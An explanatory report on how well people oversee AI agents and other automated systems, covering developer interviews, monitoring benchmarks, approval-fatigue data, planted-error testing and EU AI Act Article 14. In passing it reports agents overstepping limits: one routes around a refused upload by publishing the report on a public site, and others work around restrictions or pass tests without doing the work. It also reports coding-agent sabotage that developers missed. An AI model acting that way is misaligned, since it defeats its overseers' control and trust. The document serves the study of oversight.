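Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight:

| When | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | They knew little about how the agent worked, and it sometimes ignored instructions |
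| Planning with the agent | Revised its plan and split the task into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail it needed |
| While it ran | Rarely watched, and mostly did not read its reasoning | Correcting it midway was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop and restart |
| Afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after each fix |

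The developers put most of their supervision effort into the periods before and after the agent acts, which is close to what Baum and colleagues recommend. This pattern is partly a result of the interviewers asking about each period separately. Live monitoring was probably rare because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now often run for hours, and a quick look at the end is a much weaker check on three hours of work than on three minutes of it.

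To save time in reviews, the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. Any of these shortcuts could let the cancelled orders through. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, but agreement is useful only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

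Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and nobody can read everything. But interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

### Running several agents at once

ParallelPilot is a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once. It shows which tasks would change the same files, keeps a log of each agent's work, and has a dashboard that highlights agents that have finished or need an answer. Long and colleagues tested it with 16 developers at Microsoft. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

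| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (self-rated, 1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7)* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7)* | 3.94 | 4.13 |

*Difference not statistically significant.

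In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most waiting came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. The dashboard seems to solve this problem for coding agents, and it raised fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, by about one.

ParallelPilot did not clearly help people correct an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to divide effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation, control and timely intervention. ParallelPilot mainly improved observation, and may have somewhat reduced users' knowledge of the system. Two participants said that checking each agent by hand had refreshed their memory of what it was doing. Another admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the tool.

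The tasks also left out code review, so the 63% gain in speed may shrink once somebody has to check the results, and the experiment can't show whether people with more agents miss more errors. Missed errors are a concern because Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by their coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them.

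### Choices that users were not shown

Another AI model could read the whole record and point out the choices that deserve a person's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test this, using 300 examples from software engineering. In 100 of them, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's specification, so the code did things the specification no longer covered. In another 100, they changed a program's behavior in five places so that it contradicted the specification but still passed every existing test. The last 100 come from real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided.

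In the real sessions, the eight AI models tested as monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. When software first organised the record into linked requests, actions and results, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Three models reading the unorganised record averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third.

These monitors would help a supervisor who has no other way to check the agent, but they miss too much to be the only check. The real sessions may make the problem look easier than it is, because they include only choices that a user eventually noticed. The benchmark also tests only the AI monitors, so it doesn't show whether people would act on a good warning.

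Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a test of an online service had passed by reusing an old response without contacting it. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. Five selected cases can't establish a success rate, but they show what a useful warning looks like. For the warehouse, such a warning would be "The definition of a late order changed", with a link to the line of code.

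### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as these requests repeat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts.

This figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative, though they may reject a harmless plan simply because they want something else.

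Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. An automated check judged the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the check, the testers refused only 6, or about 5%. People who review prompts this way are a poor backup for the check, because they are least likely to catch the commands it misses.

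Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

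Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had blanket approval to act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it.

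*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 500 actions a day and 5 are dangerous. If it asks about all 500 and the tired reviewer catches 10% of the dangerous ones, an average of 4.5 get through. If a filter selects 20 actions, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer has time to catch 75% of those 4, an average of 2 get through. Attackers may also tire reviewers deliberately, which Google DeepMind anticipates in work cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

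### Where to put the human check

Approving each step is only one of several options:

| Approach | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | A person can stop any action | Approval fatigue | A few actions that nobody can undo |
| Set limits in advance | Works when nobody is watching | Nobody can foresee every case | Data and systems the task doesn't need |
| Review a batch | Shows how the steps fit together | Comes after the actions | Reversible work, or work on a copy |
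| Automated check that escalates to a person | Doesn't tire | Misses some dangers, and people may over-rely on it | Large numbers of routine actions |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared all of these except batch review. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

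| | Approve each step | Automated check | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people put off most decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action they had not requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every step. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

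The result is only suggestive. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The difference from the automated check was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the actions, such as a call to confirm a flight, were harmless enough that a sensible person might welcome them. A session of about 11 minutes is also too short to show much fatigue.

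Limits have to cover outcomes as well as particular actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another path when a person refuses permission. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, which is why batch review is useful. For example, an agent may have permission to read the customer list and to email suppliers, but nobody wants it to email the list to a supplier.

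The warehouse manager could combine all four approaches. The agent works on a copy of the dispatch system, without access to payments or customer addresses, and an automated check screens its commands. The manager reviews the finished batch, starting with any change to how the software measures success. The agent needs separate approval only to install the new software on the live system.

People should stay involved because they can improve an agent's work as well as veto its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents performed better with a person's help than alone.

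### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Any such arrangement still needs a person who is good at checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face more material than they can review, so they approve it quickly and use shortcuts. They also do less of the work themselves, so they understand it less and gradually lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports, which people check even less carefully.

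This is a position paper with no new measurements, and the evidence for each step differs:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny falls as prompts add up | Refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test | Measured on agent prompts, but in different people |
| People understand less of the work they hand over | Interviews with developers and ParallelPilot users | Self-reports |
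| Skill fades over months | Studies of colonoscopy and flying | Other kinds of work, with mixed results |
| Careless approvals teach agents to be harder to check | People prefer and trust AI models that agree with them | Inferred |

A break may cure the tiredness in the first row, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow agent supervisors for months, test them on comparable errors at the start and end, and compare them with people who work without agents. Until then, there is good evidence that attention degrades, but it is only plausible that skill does too.

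Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers to adopt. Developers can ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, group related changes for review, and let software check anything that needs no judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them practise without AI, and drop targets that reward volume. To monitor reviewers, employers can also plant errors or watch for review times that don't increase when the work gets more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. Many of the remedies come from research in other fields, so it is unclear how much they help people who supervise agents.

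People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but adapting doesn't guarantee better oversight. Developers have adapted by putting more effort into planning, but also by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines because people have to authorise an agent's actions as it works, rather than just evaluate what it returns. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

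Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface makes up for an exhausting schedule. ParallelPilot supports their reservations, since it improved awareness much more than control. Anthropic's experiment supports the case for better tools, because a tool did far better than people at spotting dangerous commands. For that job, replacing the human check may make more sense than improving it. Deciding whether a cancelled order counts as late is different, because the answer depends on what the company wants.

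The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could make matters worse. That is a good answer for now. Better alignment would prevent many errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to catch because they would be rare.

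### Managing an agent like an employee

Six participants in Long and colleagues' two studies compared supervising agents to managing people. One, an engineering manager, checked on agents much as they checked on junior staff in regular progress meetings, asking whether the work was advancing and whether the approach made sense.

Baum and colleagues note that economists' theory of delegation recommends specifying what the delegate may do, requiring reports, and setting limits that expose deviations. These measures make sense for AI agents too. But the theory assumes that delegates have their own interests, which an employer can influence with pay. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so a bonus or a warning gives it no incentive.

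An agent also lacks what people learn on the job. After a year at the warehouse, an employee would probably know that customers often cancel because an order is late. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent could forget even an important technical decision within hours.

An agent's track record is also less informative than an employee's. An employee who did good work last month will probably do good work next month, but a software update can change an agent's behavior overnight. Ten copies of one agent are likely to share a blind spot that ten employees would not all have.

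An agent may keep working from its own false statement, whereas employees tend to be more careful after a mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues found that knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones in recorded coding sessions and in benchmark tasks. This evidence is exploratory, and the coding sessions used to test the predictions contained only 52 errors. But it suggests checking an agent more closely after an error, or restarting it without the faulty history. Restarting an agent is much easier than replacing an employee mid-job.

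In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents had gone beyond what people intended, sometimes by working around a restriction. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limited what the agents could reach and didn't depend on anyone watching them more closely. A company that uses agents should decide in advance who can cut off their access, and make sure that person learns of incidents from a source other than the agent's own reports.

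## Testing whether supervision works

A company can appoint someone to cut off a misbehaving agent and still not know whether that person would act in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human oversight by its results, defining it as effective to the extent that it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe.

### What effective oversight has to achieve

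Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** the person notices that the machine is wrong and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so well that the two together do better than either would alone.

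A driver who promptly takes over in response to every alert may never notice a mistake that triggers no alert. Testing takeovers therefore doesn't show whether drivers can detect errors. A company should decide which of the three it relies on before testing.

Serious harm is usually too rare for testers to judge supervision by counting it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian. Testers mostly have to measure whether supervisors do the things that prevent harm, and infer from that how well supervision prevents it.

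Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions. The person must be able to take an action that changes the outcome (causal power) and know enough to see the risk and choose that action (epistemic access). They must also have self-control, which a very dull job can take away, and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

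The four conditions help explain why a test went badly. Suppose a remote agent wrongly tells a robotaxi to pass a school bus. The video may have been poor, the agent may have been exhausted, or the company may have paid its agents for speed. Each cause needs a different remedy. Sterz and colleagues add that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. If they are right, an operator who lacked one of them is the wrong person to blame, as in many of the cases that Elish calls moral crumple zones.

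### Three layers of oversight in a hiring system

Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and change the software, training or procedures. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

Their template is a form for describing the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and how each layer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. One of their four worked examples is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially if English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower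 the score.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Scores for different groups over time | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports of possible unfairness | Stop the software and suggest a fix |

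Filling in the form revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. It also makes other weaknesses easy to spot. The hiring manager has to check the scores but also finish quickly, which is a reason to accept them. The compliance officer depends on reports, and so won't learn of a bias that nobody else notices. All three decide when to step in largely at their own discretion, with no fixed threshold.

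A completed template describes the oversight a company intends to have. The company has to test whether the hiring manager actually catches bad scores, starting with the cheapest method.

### Walkthroughs

In a walkthrough, supervisors use drawings or a mock-up to go through a scenario and explain what they would see and do at each step. A hiring manager might work through five applications, one with a crackling recording, and find that the warning about poor audio is on a different screen from the score.

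The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a stricter version for control rooms, set out in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The company lists the alarms, information and controls that each task needs, and checks the design against the list. It records anything missing and any display that no task seems to need.

Walkthroughs can take place before the system exists, but they are too easy. Everyone knows a fault is coming, nobody is tired, and people describe what they ought to do. A walkthrough can therefore prove that supervision will fail, for instance because nobody has permission to stop the software, but it can't prove that supervision will work.

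### Simulator trials with real crews

The next step is to see what people do under realistic conditions. The nuclear industry calls this integrated system validation, and NUREG-0711 describes it in unusual detail.

The testers must have had no part in the design. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The testers must not pick the best crews or reuse people from earlier evaluations. Crews train until their performance is stable, but never on the test scenarios. The simulator has to match the real control room down to its noise, its lighting and the delay before a reading appears.

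Test scenarios have to include failed instruments, minimum staffing, and sudden jumps from a quiet shift to a busy one. Testers should not favour textbook accidents or scenarios that are easy to stage. One hard case is a leak between the reactor's cooling water and its steam system when the radiation monitors that would normally detect it have also failed. The crew sees only slight changes in pressures and levels, which could have other causes. The procedures help the crew treat the symptoms, but the crew may have to work out the cause from its knowledge of the plant.

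Testers record the state of the plant and the crew's actions, workload and situation awareness (which can be measured with SAGAT, among other methods). They label every measure in advance as pass/fail or diagnostic. If a crew falls short on a pass/fail measure, the designers have to resolve the problem before the design can go ahead. Diagnostic measures help explain what went wrong. Labeling the measures in advance makes it harder to dismiss one as unimportant after a bad result.

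Even a trial this careful can mislead. Participants know they are being watched and may try to excel, and testers can give away the answer with a hint. The NRC recommends standard briefings, and scripted replies from anyone the crew might telephone. It also warns that a simulator may lack the conflict between production and safety, since shutting down a simulated plant loses no money. A simulator can also omit what makes a fault hard to handle. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the cockpit alerts.

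Real crews are also difficult to compare. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that operators can reach a good outcome by many different routes. In the NRC's programme, a member of the research team therefore played the senior operator to keep the runs similar. This makes the measurements less variable, but it removes the crew's own leader, whose decisions may matter most in a real emergency. The studies also found that physiological measures, such as brain and heart activity, showed effects that participants' own workload ratings sometimes did not.

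### Planted errors in live work

Once a system is in use, testers can plant errors among the real cases and count how many the supervisor catches. Airport security software already does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and notifying the screener afterwards. In the hiring system, a tester could attach a score of 20 to an excellent interview and see whether the manager overrules it.

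Suppose she catches every planted error. If her true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. The exact figures are:

| Planted errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

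The same calculation applies to simulator trials. If eight crews all pass a scenario, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 planted errors if none are missed, 473 if one is missed and 628 if two are. Testers have to set the number in advance. If they stop when the results look good, or discard a miss because the error was "unfair", the calculation no longer holds.

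Testing one manager on 300 planted errors, at two a day, takes about seven months of working days, and the software may change several times during the test. Ten managers could get through the 300 in three weeks, but the result would describe only the average manager. The average miss rate would be 1% if every manager missed 1%, or if one missed 10% and the other nine missed none.

Planted errors can also make supervisors look better than they are. People spot errors more easily when errors are common, so if one score in 1,000 is normally wrong and testers make it one in 50, they have made the job easier. Supervisors may also learn to recognise the fakes. Replaying mistakes the machine really made is better than inventing them, though it still leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed.

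The test must also be harmless. A planted score has to be removed before it can prevent an applicant from getting an interview. Planting a false reading in a moving car or a running reactor could cause an accident, so this kind of test should be run in a simulator for those machines.

### Review times, overrides and near misses

Companies can also track ordinary work, which costs little and never stops. Each of the usual measures is ambiguous:

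| Measure | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the material | Experts are quick, and anyone can leave a page open |
| Override rate | A supervisor who accepts everything | A good machine needs few overrides, and an override can be wrong |
| Near misses | Dangers that nearly caused harm | Reports increase when people feel safer reporting, even if the danger is unchanged |

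Override rates are much more informative if someone later finds out whether the person or the machine was right. This is often possible in medicine, where a later scan or operation may settle the diagnosis. It is much harder in hiring, because the company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

Counts of near misses depend on blame-free reporting and on machines that record what happened. Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an online forum, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety.

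These measures get worse once they become targets. If a company requires managers to override 5% of scores, a manager can comply by changing the scores of applicants who had no chance. Tracking every pause is also surveillance, and people who feel watched may put their effort into looking careful. Publishing only team totals, and keeping them out of pay decisions, reduces both problems. But team totals make it harder to find the one manager who misses 10%, so a company may need to allow individual results for coaching only.

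The NRC combines tracking with repeated tests. A plant has to watch for trends in human performance and correct a decline before it affects safety, but it does not have to redo its full validation periodically. Regular simulator training is one source of data. For emergencies that nobody can reproduce, the plant uses the closest evidence it has.

### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose the hiring software scores 10,000 applicants a year and gets 4% badly wrong, which makes 400 errors. In tests with planted errors, the manager misses 5%. (These figures are invented.) Multiplying them gives the errors that get past both:

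10,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 20

This estimate is correct only if she misses real errors as often as planted ones. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors come from recordings so poor that she can't follow the applicant either, and she misses 70 of them. If she misses 5% of the other 300, or 15, the total is 85, more than four times the estimate. Poor recordings cause the software and the manager to fail on the same applicants, and the planted errors couldn't reveal this because they used clear recordings.

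In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check allowed 11% and the human testers approved 86%. If the two had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both, but 110 did. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few.

A supervisor can also add errors. The hiring manager corrects 315 of the 400 bad scores, but if she wrongly overrules 4% of the 9,600 good ones, she adds 384 errors, and the company would have made fewer mistakes without her. As the machine improves, fewer wrong overrulings are enough to outweigh her corrections. With software that makes only 40 errors, wrongly overruling 0.4% of the good scores would add about as many errors as she could possibly correct.

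Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which is often wrong. When a robotaxi is near a school bus, one necessary stop may justify many needless ones.

### When people and AI do better together

The best-known evidence on synergy is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues. It covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

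The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. The hiring arithmetic suggests this is because someone who is less accurate than the machine has trouble telling which of its outputs to overrule.

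The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are an outdated guide to what AI can do. Their results also varied widely. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a supervisor whose job is to prevent a rare disaster, because that person could lower the average slightly and still be worth having.

Later results mostly fit the pattern. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Anthropic's test, adding human approval raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

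A different division of work can do better. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of possible answers, designed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software uses it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. People spend their effort on the uncertain cases, but nobody checks the cases where the set has only one answer and that answer is wrong.

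### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that a law requiring a human overseer may do harm if people often fail to improve on the machine. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can do the checking these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person checking it. Green wants to make institutions responsible instead, by requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using it.

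One reply is that the evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and to growing knowledge of what helps them do so. This shows that oversight can work in some settings, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works in the case at hand.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) replies with a legal argument that requiring effective oversight may protect people better than requiring a person to take part in each decision. Someone who approves everything can satisfy a participation rule, whereas effective oversight requires preparation and a real capacity to reduce risk. The paper concedes that there is no agreed threshold for "effective".

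A further practical objection to Green's position is that abolishing the requirement might leave the same flawed system running with nobody able to stop it. That is a good reason to keep a stop button, but a weak one for counting the person beside it as a safeguard. Green's position is strongest against a company that can offer only a job title as evidence of supervision, and much weaker against one that has tested its supervisors on the machine's own errors.

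### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main law on the subject, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

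These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

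Many of the machines that people supervise fall outside Article 14. Cars, aircraft and ships come under their own product laws. The amending law also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act. This exemption probably covers the warehouse robots, though the European Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely on their own.

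The hiring system is clearly covered. The Act does not prescribe particular tests, but these would give good evidence for each ability:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Ask managers to pick out the recordings that the software is likely to score badly |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Show some managers a wrong score and others no score, and compare their decisions |
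| Interpret the output | Have managers explain what a score of 60 does and does not tell them |
| Disregard or override it | Plant errors, and check that an override really changes who gets an interview |
| Stop the system | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

Most of these tests need the employer's own managers working at their normal pace. Only the employer can prove that managers use an override button, even if the vendor has proved that the software has one.

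Documents are easier to produce than test results. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist that includes who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens, and whether the overseers have adequate training. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes further by including an assessment of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to keep records without being evidence that effective oversight was possible. For example, the entry "score accepted, 14:02" doesn't show whether the manager had listened to the recording.

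For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation adds little if both people look at the same blurred picture.

The Act also sets no maximum miss rate. Technical standards will add some detail, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *the eu ai act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). If the standards require only a named overseer, a training certificate and a log, a company could comply even if the manager it names accepts every score. A useful standard would specify which errors the overseer must catch, the highest acceptable miss rate for each, and how many trials are needed to show that the overseer meets those limits.
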